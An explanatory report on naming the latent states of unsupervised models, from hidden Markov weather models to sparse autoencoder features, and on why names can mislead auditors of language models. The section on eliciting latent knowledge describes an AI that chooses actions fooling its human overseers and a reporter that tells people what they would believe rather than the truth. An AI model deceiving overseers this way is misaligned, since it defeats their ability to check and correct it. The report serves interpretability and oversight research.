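# Naming the latent states of unsupervised models so that people can audit them

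## Why learned states have no names, and what an audit asks of them

In unsupervised learning, a program looks for structure in data that has no labels. It may sort the days in a few decades of weather records into a handful of types, extract themes from a library, or find thousands or millions of recurring patterns in the internal activity of a large neural network. Each type, theme or pattern is a *latent state* ("state" for short), an internal variable or category that the model learned and that nobody observes directly in the data.

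Training identifies a latent state only by a number, its index in a table. Before a person can use the state, somebody has to give it a *name*: a word, phrase or sentence for what it stands for. Statisticians have long done this by hand for models with five or ten states, where a bad name usually does little harm. Bad names became a more serious problem when researchers began to extract states from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to read the names to find out whether a model contains something dangerous.

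### A weather model with two states

The hidden Markov model is about the simplest model in which the problem appears. Gallegos-Herrada, Leos-Barajas and Rosenthal (2026), in *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality*, define it as a sequence of hidden states and a sequence of recorded observations. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

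Suppose a statistician fits such a model, with two states, to a record of wet and dry days. The fit returns *transition probabilities*, the chances that a day in one state leads to a day in the same state or in the other, and *emission probabilities*, the chances of wet and dry weather within each state. It also returns the chance of starting in each state. The fitting program adjusts all of these until the record is as probable as it can make it; that probability is the *likelihood*. Here is an illustrative result, with invented numbers:

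| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the record starts here | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a day in this state is wet | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the next day is in the same state | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Four sequences of states could lie behind a two-day record of dry then wet. The probability for "1 then 1" is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0432, and the same arithmetic gives 0.0864 for "1 then 2", 0.0032 for "2 then 1" and 0.0384 for "2 then 2". The likelihood is their sum, 0.1712. Exchanging the two columns, so that the wet state becomes number 1, only reorders the four products, so the sum is still 0.1712.

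This holds for any number of states and any length of record. Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues write the likelihood as a product of matrices,

$$L = \delta^{\top} D(y_1)\,\Gamma\, D(y_2) \cdots \Gamma\, D(y_T)\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\delta$ holds the starting probabilities, $\Gamma$ the transition probabilities, and $D(y_t)$ has on its diagonal the probability of day $t$'s weather in each state. Renumbering the states means replacing $\delta$ by $P\delta$, $\Gamma$ by $P\Gamma P^{\top}$ and each $D$ by $PDP^{\top}$, where $P$ is a matrix that only shuffles rows. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity, every $P$ in the product cancels against its neighbour, the last one leaves the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ as it was, and $L$ does not change. A model with K states therefore has K! equivalent numberings: two for two states, 720 for six, 3,628,800 for ten.

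More data cannot settle how a model's states should be numbered. *Modeling rainfalls using a seasonal hidden markov model* (Touron, 2017) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probabilities of all possible records determine every parameter of its rainfall model except the order in which the states are numbered. Touron had 66 years of daily rainfall from each of twelve German stations, and a longer record would have left the numbering just as open.

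The tie causes trouble even before anyone tries to name the states. Statisticians often draw many plausible versions of a model and average them, and *A latent space hidden Markov model for clustering views* (2026) warns that quantities belonging to one state can be averaged only after the analyst has aligned the numbering across draws. (In the toy example, averaging "state 1" over both numberings gives a state that is wet 45% of the time, which describes neither state.) A common remedy, used in *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024), is to sort the states by some parameter such as their mean. Sorting makes "state 1" refer to the same thing in every draw, but a person has to choose the parameter, and the states still have numbers rather than names.

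Even after the numbering is fixed, there may be more than one set of states to name. Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues point out that the likelihood can have several peaks that are not just renumberings of one another, so an analyst who finds only one peak may get substantially different estimates from an analyst who finds another. Their example is a pair of three-state models of blue whale dives.

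When people name learned states after fitting a model, some states may go unnamed. Touron, Hoang and Parey (2018), in *Bivariate modelling of precipitation and temperature using a non-homogeneous hidden Markov model*, fitted a six-state model to daily temperature and rainfall at Verona from 1954 to 2014, and interpreted the states only after the fit. They count a state as dry when its probability of a dry day is close to 1 and as wet when it is close to 0. They found probabilities of 0.88, 0.68, 0.93, 0.95, 0.09 and 0.09 for states 1 to 6. They call states 1, 3 and 4 mostly dry and states 5 and 6 rainy, and they give state 2 no name.

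Touron and colleagues probably left state 2 unnamed because its chance of rain is close to the average. At Verona, 66% of all days are dry, and the probability of a dry day in state 2 is 0.68. Whatever distinguishes the state must be in the temperatures, the amount of rain or the time of year. The names they did assign are also coarser than the states, since "mostly dry" covers states 1 and 4, the most frequent in summer, and state 3, the most frequent in winter. None of this hurt their project, which was to generate realistic artificial weather for planning electricity supply. They remark that only the simulated series matter for that purpose, so the model would work just as well with every state unnamed.

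### Clusters, topics and features

A *cluster* is a group of items that a model puts together because they resemble one another. In a mixture model, the usual statistical version, every item has a hidden group number and every group has its own distribution of observations. *label.switching* (2015), which describes a software package for aligning these numbers, presents the hidden Markov model as a generalisation of the mixture model in which the hidden numbers form a chain. Clusters are therefore like the weather states without the transitions, and K clusters can also be numbered in K! ways.

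A *topic* is the equivalent of a latent state in a model of text. A topic model takes a collection of documents, returns a set of probability distributions over words, and treats each document as a blend of them. For example, an analyst might see the likely words "loan, rate, deposit, branch" and label them "banking". The model has not named the topic, even though its output consists of words. The list corresponds to a state's emission probabilities, and "banking" is the analyst's guess about what the words have in common.

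The third kind of state matters most for AI safety, and it needs more explaining. While a language model processes a piece of text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, an *activation*. Single positions in that list rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more things than it has positions, so that they overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to pull them apart. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the general idea: an *encoder* turns the input into an internal code, a *decoder* turns the code back into the input, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few units of the code inactive. In one common form, with $x$ for the activation,

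$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero (that is all ReLU does). This gives $f$, with one number per *feature*, and there are usually many more features than positions in $x$. The decoder adds up the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by its feature's number, to produce the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. In the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which training makes as small as possible, the squared distance is the *reconstruction loss* and the sum is the *sparsity* penalty; $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. (Designers also hold the columns of $W_d$ to a fixed length. Otherwise training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen the columns to match, and the penalty would fall to almost nothing without making the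 code any sparser.)

Shuffling the features, together with their rows in $W_e$ and columns in $W_d$, leaves $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged, just as in the weather model. Šekrst and Geld also point out that no term in the loss rewards readable features, so the dictionary would score equally well if no person could understand a single entry. Many entries do make sense, but somebody has to establish that afterwards, typically by collecting *activating examples*, the inputs on which a feature is active, and looking for what they share.

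Features are also harder to name than weather states because of how the fit describes them. It describes a weather state completely in terms people already understand, such as rainfall and temperature. A feature is a direction among thousands of unnamed positions, so a labeller (the person or model that writes the name) has to work from examples, which cover only part of the feature's behaviour.

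### A world model learned from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described the setting in which missing names would do the most damage. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he says a system *learns from scratch* if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through what it learns in its own lifetime. A designer or evolution may supply the learning algorithm and the overall wiring, but not the content. Byrnes argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns this way, and that engineers may one day build an AI on the same principles.

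The claim about the brain is contested. He is unsure how mainstream it is and says that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would reject it. The dispute matters little for naming, because an ordinary neural network that starts from random weights also learns from scratch by his definition.

Such an AI would store its knowledge of the world in one or more huge data structures holding what Byrnes calls "a mountain of unlabeled information", from the usual colour of tyres to knacks for solving a certain type of maths problem. If a programmer wants the system to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, the code has to point to the abstract concept in that goal. At best, the concept is in an entry whose address the programmer doesn't know, and early in training it may not exist yet. Byrnes compares the programmer's position to evolution's. A genome cannot make an animal want many descendants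 by marking that concept as good, because it holds no information about which neurons, if any, will come to represent the concept.

Byrnes favours research into having programmers inspect the learned structure and write in the names, but he warns against relying on it. Some entries may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of tacit rules that a charismatic salesperson follows, and millions of entries would each need careful scrutiny. These two difficulties also apply to today's language models. His other two concern an AI that keeps learning while it runs. A name that was right last week may be wrong today, so the developer would have to keep pausing the system to check, and a less careful competitor who never paused would pull ahead. The weather model does not have this problem because its states do not change after it is fitted.

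Another response is to build the AI with a more explicit structure, so that a person could at least see the parts and how they connect. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, propose a design along these lines: a hierarchy of networks that predict states and choose actions at several levels of abstraction, with a language model turning summaries of the latent state into readable language. They expect the result to be safer and more interpretable than current systems. But an explicit structure doesn't name the individual states, and they leave open how those names would be assigned.

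The two-state weather model shows why even a complete, explicit graph doesn't tell a reader what its states mean. The graph has two nodes, an arrow in each direction between them, and a probability on each arrow. Anyone can read it when the nodes are labeled "dry" and "rain". Without those labels, the same graph could equally well describe a rising and a falling stock market, or a whale that alternates between two kinds of dive, and hidden Markov models are used for both markets and animal movement. The arrows show only what follows what, so a reader has to look at the emissions to learn what the nodes are. In a large world model, most nodes would presumably connect only to other nodes and have no emissions of their own to inspect.

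Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers drew a graph of which features contributed to which, and a feature named "Texas" became active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Without the feature names, an auditor could tell from the graph that some intermediate feature contributed to "Austin", but not what that feature represented.

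### What an audit does with names

An *audit* investigates a model to find dangerous knowledge, goals or behaviour, or to support the claim that there are none. An auditor can do much of this from outside, by questioning the model and watching what it does. Names help in two ways when the auditor examines the model's internal states.

In a *search*, the auditor starts from a worry in words, such as "deceiving the user", looks for states whose names match, and then studies when those states are active. The Verona model shows how this can fail even when every name is reasonable. A search for "rain" returns states 5 and 6 but misses state 2, which has no name and in which rain falls on roughly one day in three. With six states the auditor could read the whole table, but nobody can do that with a million features. An empty result may then mean that the model has no such state, or that it has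 one under a name the auditor would never think to type. Supporting the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous requires ruling out the second possibility for every state. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will make a version of this mistake with tools that describe activations in free text, by taking the absence of an alarming description as exoneration.

The other use is *reading*. The auditor starts from a case, such as a conversation in which the model did something odd, lists the states active at that moment, and uses their names to work out what was going on. In the weather model, this means computing the most probable state for a given day and looking up its name. A day in state 1 is labelled "mostly dry", but it rained on about 12 in 100 such days. The name is a fair summary of the state but misleading for those rainy days. Audits concentrate on cases where a model behaved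 strangely, which are also the cases least like the examples the labeller used to write the name.

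## What makes a name right or wrong

The name "mostly dry" for a state of the Verona weather model works well for someone planning a season's water supply but badly for someone who wants to know whether it rained on a particular day. So the way to judge a name is to work out what a reader would predict from it and check those predictions.

For a state inside a language model, a name bundles together three claims that people can test separately:

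- *Inputs:* the state is active on a certain kind of text and inactive on the rest.
- *Output:* when the state is active, it changes what the model writes in a certain way.
- *Range:* both of these hold over some collection of inputs, such as English web pages or maths problems.

Labellers usually write only a few words, such as "harmful requests", that describe the inputs. An auditor who suppresses that state to stop the model from helping with harmful requests also assumes that the state affects the output in the way the name suggests. If the auditor does this on Swahili text, they also assume that the name holds for Swahili. Often nobody has tested either assumption.

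### Precision and recall

To test the claim about inputs, give a person or a language model the name and a pile of passages, ask which passages should activate the state, and compare the answers with the passages that do. *Precision* is the share of the picked passages that really activate the state. *Recall* is the share of the activating passages that the scorer picked. (Papers that judge a state as a detector of some concept swap the two terms, because they treat the concept as the truth and the state as the guess.)

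For example, a state might be active on 100 of 100,000 passages, while its name fits 400 passages, 80 of which activate the state.

| | State active | State inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name picks out the passage | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Name does not pick it out | 20 | 99,580 | 99,600 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is 80/100 = 0.80, which is decent. Precision is 80/400 = 0.20, so a reader who uses the name to predict when the state is active will be wrong in four out of five of those predictions. Plain accuracy, the share of all passages that the name sorts correctly, is (80 + 99,580)/100,000 = 99.66%, but this means very little because a scorer who always answered "inactive" would get 99.90%.

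A common remedy is to test names on equal numbers of active and inactive passages. This name would then be correct for 80% of the active passages and 99.68% of the inactive ones, for an average of about 90%. The 320 false alarms have almost no effect on the score because there are 99,900 inactive passages. A random sample of 100 inactive passages contains 0.32 false alarms on average, and nearly three in four such samples contain none.

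Let $\pi$ be the share of passages on which the state is active, $r$ the recall, and $q$ the share of inactive passages that the name wrongly picks out. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{balanced score} = \frac{r + (1-q)}{2}.$$

The balanced score doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it overstates the quality of a name more when the state is rarer. If the state were active on one passage in ten, with $r$ and $q$ as before, the balanced score would still be about 90%, but the precision would be 0.97.

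Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, report that most of the features they studied are active in less than 0.1% of their data. They score each name on 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it is inactive, and they acknowledge a weakness in this test. If a feature is active on a word only in certain contexts, randomly chosen inactive passages will seldom contain that word, so the test can't distinguish "this word in these contexts" from "this word anywhere".

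Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how well 18 scoring measures handle this. They start with an imaginary state that is active on the pets in six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The name "animal" gets perfect recall because it covers every pet, and "dog" gets perfect precision because every dog activates the state. Only a measure that combines precision and recall can single out "pet", such as the number of inputs that both fit the name and activate the state, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

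Oikarinen and colleagues then took real states with known concepts and made each concept too broad by adding random inputs until it was twice its size. A sound measure should then give a lower score. Recall never fell, and balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of the states. Five measures passed both this test and its opposite, which removes half of the concept's inputs. They include correlation, the overlap measure and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). In the example above, these three come to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.32, which is much closer than 90% to how useful the name would be to a reader. Oikarinen and colleagues also note that one of the most common checks, showing people a state's strongest examples and asking whether the name fits, measures only recall.

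### Names that cover too much or too little

Most of the real cases that Paulo and colleagues describe come from a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer, trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. The name of feature 2 in layer 8 is too broad. It reads "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark about formal tone. The feature is active on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because". The labeller identified the right sort of word, and a scorer given passages with marked words could tell correct markings from incorrect ones 90% of the time. But most English passages contain a linking verb. When the scorer had to judge whether the feature was active anywhere in a passage (the *detection* score), it was right only 43% of the time, worse than guessing.

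Feature 209 of the same layer got a name that was too narrow. The labeller, a language model, was given only the strongest examples and described buffers, things that separate or protect other things. Given examples from the feature's whole range of strength, it added "buff", "buffs" and *Buffy*, the television series, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

This feature also has several meanings under one name. They include buffer zones and the vampire slayer Buffy, which have little in common except the letters "buff", and a reader who saw only the name "buffer" would not expect Buffy. Oikarinen and colleagues classify this error as a form of narrowness, since the name covers one of the feature's meanings and misses the others.

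Showing the labeller more varied examples does not always help. For feature 293 of layer 32, the strongest examples led to a name about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. A wider sample led to a vague name about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above chance.

### A correlate in place of the cause

A name can pass tests on ordinary text and still be wrong about why the state is active. Researchers who look for "reasoning features" usually pick the features whose activity differs most between worked solutions and ordinary text. Worked solutions also contain phrases like "wait", "therefore" and "let us consider", so a feature picked this way may be responding to those phrases rather than to reasoning.

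Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected the top 100 such features in each of several models and layers. They then took a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. In the main experiments, this raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, and the increase was large for 23% to 66%.

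For 248 features that the inserted words did not affect, Ma and colleagues asked a language model to find counterexamples by writing non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrasing reasoning text to deactivate it. The model succeeded to some degree with all of them, usually within two rounds, and none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. A determined search will find exceptions to many useful names, so these results don't show how often "reasoning" would mislead on ordinary text. They do show that the name poorly describes what the features respond to, since many were active on openers such as "Let's break down".

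Feature 1053 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B was one of the three features that best separated maths solutions from ordinary text. When Ma and colleagues steered the model by amplifying this feature, accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is weak evidence against calling it a reasoning feature, because a strong change to almost any state can damage a model. Ma and colleagues also don't treat the steering result as a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

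Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why sparse autoencoders would favour cues. Suppose that an activation during reasoning consists of one fixed direction for the cue, plus variation spread over many directions, since people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. Suppose also that each direction has its own feature. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then shrinks every feature by $\lambda/2$ and sets any feature smaller than that to zero. For illustration, suppose the cue and the variation each have size 1, the variation is spread over 400 directions, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Each of the other directions typically has a size of about 0.05, below the cutoff of 0.1, and by their theorem at most about 5% of the variation's energy (its squared length) survives. They present this calculation as motivation for their experiments; it is idealised and does not describe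 full training.

Choosing the top 100 features with general questions instead of maths problems produced a list that shared only between 11 and 32 features with the maths list. A name based on a feature's behaviour on maths problems may not apply outside maths.

### One meaning spread over several states

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model in the same family, "starts with L" had split into two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. This *feature splitting* does little harm if a labeller finds both features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as the division of a broad feature's region into several parts that barely overlap and together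 still cover the whole region.

In *feature absorption*, a broad feature is inactive on some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it appears to detect. Feature 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on the token "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues prompted the model to give the first letter of "short" and measured the effect of switching off each feature, to find out which one the model relied on. Switching off feature 1085 did far more damage than switching off any other. The effect disappeared when they removed from 1085 the part of its direction that represents "starts with S". Feature 1085 therefore represents both the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S. The name "the word *short*" would describe its inputs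 correctly but its effect on the output incompletely.

The cause is the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ and $w$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The activation on "short" contains $s + w$. Two features could rebuild this exactly with an activation of 1 each, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing along $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ could do so with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore pushes training toward the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays off for this word. This can happen whenever a narrow concept always comes with a broader one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of pigs and mammals.

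Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy setting with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another. They also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on real language models, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases in which one absorbing feature dominates and the general feature is completely off.

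A labeller who looks only at examples that activate feature 6510 will never see "short", so "starts with S" will fit every example. The accurate name would be "starts with S, except for *short* and some other words", but nobody can identify those other words without testing words that start with S and don't activate the feature.

### A state whose effect is simpler than its inputs

Paulo and colleagues found a feature, number 157 in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, whose activating passages have no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, close to chance. But when they increased the feature's activity, the model produced words related to reputation. The feature is active where the next word is likely to be one of these, which can happen in passages about almost anything.

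If a feature predicts that a word about reputation is coming, a labeller who looks at its output can name it in one short phrase. A labeller who looks only at its inputs has to describe, in effect, everything the earlier layers computed to reach that prediction. If that labeller writes something vague instead, an auditor may conclude that the feature has no clear meaning.

The "reputation" feature is probably not a freak. In the same layer, features whose names do badly at predicting inputs tend to have effects that are slightly easier to name, though the correlation is weak. (The scores for this, called *fuzzing* and *intervention* scores, come up again with names written by language models.)

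### Hard cases

Sometimes even the best available name for a state is wrong much of the time, because the state fails to activate on many inputs similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features from a million-feature sparse autoencoder. They had a language model write new passages closely resembling each feature's activating examples, then counted how many of these passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

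Bad imitations could explain this, so Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the failed passages with the real examples, without knowing which were which. The raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% for passages that did activate the feature. The test covered only about a fifth of the sampled features, those that had enough examples and stayed active on shortened passages. Tian and colleagues suspect that this filter favours simple features.

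Their sensitivity corresponds to what this report calls the precision of a name, except that their method needs no name. If a feature is active on a fifth of all harmful requests, the name "harmful requests" has a precision of at most 0.2, even if no labeller could find better words. It still seems right to count the name as wrong, since an auditor who sees the feature inactive on a harmful request would wrongly conclude that the request is harmless, whether the labeller or the autoencoder was at fault. The remedy is to put the number in the name, as in "harmful requests, active on about one in five".

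Two names can also fit equally well. On the six pictures above, "pet" and "dog or cat" pick out the same three, so both are right over that range, though a picture of a goldfish would distinguish them. The "reputation" feature can be named both "text that is about to mention reputation" and "makes the model write about reputation". These names do not compete, because the first describes inputs and the second describes output, and a full name would include both. If two names agree on inputs, output and range, no test of the state can distinguish them, so the labeller may as well use the shorter one.

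The last hard case is a name that the labeller uses correctly but the reader misunderstands. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so they might expect a "bird" feature to respond more readily to robins. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the set of features active on a category word such as "bird" with the sets active on its members. For most categories, the overlap was almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of how typical each member was.

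Bolik and colleagues also put adjectives in front of nouns and found that some of the features active on the noun alone switched off. A reader who sees a feature named "shovel" will assume that it covers yellow shovels, and it may not. This evidence is indirect, because they studied sets of features rather than single names, and their main results come from a very small model. But it suggests that readers will take a name to imply things that are true of the everyday concept but not of the state.

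Precision and recall depend on who decides which passages a name picks out. A name may score well when the labeller decides and badly when an auditor does. The auditor's score is the one that matters for an audit. For example, a labeller might write "reasoning text" to mean text that looks like a worked solution, and an auditor might take it for the part of the model that does the reasoning. The name "phrases like *let's break down*" is much harder to misread.

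## Why a set of examples does not settle a name

Precision and recall measure a name against a state's behaviour on some pile of passages, but an auditor will use the name on passages outside the pile. A bigger pile helps, but it can't close the gap, and the reason has nothing to do with careless labellers:

1. A labeller infers a name from finitely many examples.
2. Many names fit those examples equally well but disagree about other inputs.
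3. An audit depends on the other inputs.

If all three are true, the examples alone can't justify relying on the name in an audit. Whoever names the state has to choose among the names that fit on some other basis, such as a preference for short names or a belief about how networks work, and that basis could be wrong.

The first premise describes how labellers work. The second is plausible because many patterns of activity fit any small set of examples. Suppose a labeller has seen whether a feature is active on 200 passages, and there are a million more. The feature could be active or inactive on each of the million, so $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns are consistent with the 200. Hardly any of these patterns can be described in English, but usually more than one can. For the "buffer" feature, "barriers between things" and "words that contain *buff*" would both fit the strongest examples. The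 third premise holds because audits concentrate on unusual cases.

### Grue and gavagai

Philosophers have argued about the second premise for decades. Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show how little a run of examples establishes. For some future time *t*, a thing is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after *t*. Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" in the same way with the colors swapped, and a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green". He concluded that sound induction requires the right categories as well as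 the right form of argument, and a category isn't true or false.

Names like "grue" sometimes turn out better than ordinary ones. Before 23 March 1962, chemists had never seen xenon react with anything, so "inert" fitted every test. "Inert if tested before 23 March 1962 and reactive afterwards" fitted them too, though it would have seemed absurd. On the evening of 23 March, Neil Bartlett made xenon react with platinum hexafluoride. The accurate description had been "unreactive with everything chemists have tried", which states what the tests covered.

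*Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) describes a linguist learning an unknown language with no dictionary. Speakers say yes to "Gavagai?" exactly when a rabbit prompts them, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could just as well apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, to parts still attached to a rabbit, to the single scattered mass of all rabbits, or to rabbithood. More pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of one, a part of one, a portion of the scattered mass and an instance of rabbithood. The linguist would have to ask questions like "Is this the same gavagai as that?", and they can't understand the answers until they decide which local expressions mean "same". If they decided differently, "rabbit part" could fit the answers just as well.

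Goodman's rival names make different predictions, so an observer can find out which one is right by waiting until *t* and looking at a new emerald. Quine's rival names agree on everything that could prompt a speaker to say yes or no. An auditor can often ignore Quine's kind of ambiguity, since a search for text about rabbits works equally well if the state stands for rabbit parts. The ambiguity can matter when the model combines the state with others. For example, a state that is active whenever a customer writes to a chatbot might stand for the person or for the current conversation, and the model's treatment of a customer who returns the next day may depend on which it is.

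### A reporter that is right whenever anyone can check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center, describes a more worrying form of the problem. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI uses a *predictor*, a model of what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, to search for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might swap in a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same.

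If a model correctly predicts a reassuring video because a robber will tamper with the camera, it must represent the tampering somewhere. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suppose that this predictor is a network of unnamed variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. People have their own network, with nodes like "where the diamond is". The developers therefore train a *reporter*, an additional model that reads the predictor's nodes and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

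Two different reporters would answer those cases perfectly. The *direct translator* computes the answer from the predictor's own nodes. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in the room, recording what is there, and the translator would search those nodes for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. That belief is true in every case people can check, so the two reporters give the same answers in training and have the same loss. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator has a lower training loss, because it copies the mistakes.

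Choosing between these reporters amounts to choosing whether to name what the reporter computes "the diamond is in the room" or "a person watching would think the diamond is in the room". Neither is a contrived concept like "grue", and a capable model could easily have a use for both. If the reporter is a human simulator, the AI's search for actions that people approve of will favour the actions that fool them, so the cases where the two names differ won't arise just by chance.

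Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or a different reporter. They want a training strategy that works in the worst case, so they reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their argument shows that a reporter can give good answers on the cases people can check and bad answers elsewhere, but not how often this would happen.

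### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports actual cases from BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a set of neurons (single positions in an activation). For neuron 221 of the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. A labeller who saw only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a name that did not fit the other two.

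Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, as the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, against 14% of the sets drawn at random. The figure for randomly chosen directions in BERT's activations was 82%, so a clear pattern in the top examples isn't evidence that the labeller has found a special direction.

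Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the strongest examples from different datasets have little in common. Within a region, nearby sentences have similar meanings, so the top ten for almost any direction tend to share something. People also see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found them far more readily than others. Some patterns were real, however. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset and 1.9% across all four, a small share but much larger than chance would produce.

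The obvious remedy is to draw examples from a mixed collection of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for neurons that predict a specific next word, and reports that the top examples came from at least two kinds of source in every case. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. BERT's neurons are also easy to criticize, so a defender of current methods could reasonably hope that the features of a sparse autoencoder would do better.

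### The same sentence in Serbian

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features directly. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without loss, so a feature that represents a meaning should respond the same way to both versions of a sentence. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian from a collection of professional translations, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked. The features came from Gemma 3 27B, and a language model had named them after reading the examples that activated them most strongly.

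A feature counted for a sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if its name described content rather than, say, punctuation or language. Karne then recorded how often the same feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
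| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the rate averages 30.1% across the two Serbian versions, about four times the rate for reworded English and twice the rate for Russian. The difference between the Latin and Cyrillic versions is indistinguishable from zero at layer 16 but clear at layer 53. A layer 40 feature named "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but inactive on the same sentence in Cyrillic Serbian.

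Karne warns that the gaps between languages are upper bounds. The selection guaranteed that every feature was active on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, and the English and Russian columns test rewordings of those versions. The selection did not use the Serbian versions, so the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this problem and is better evidence.

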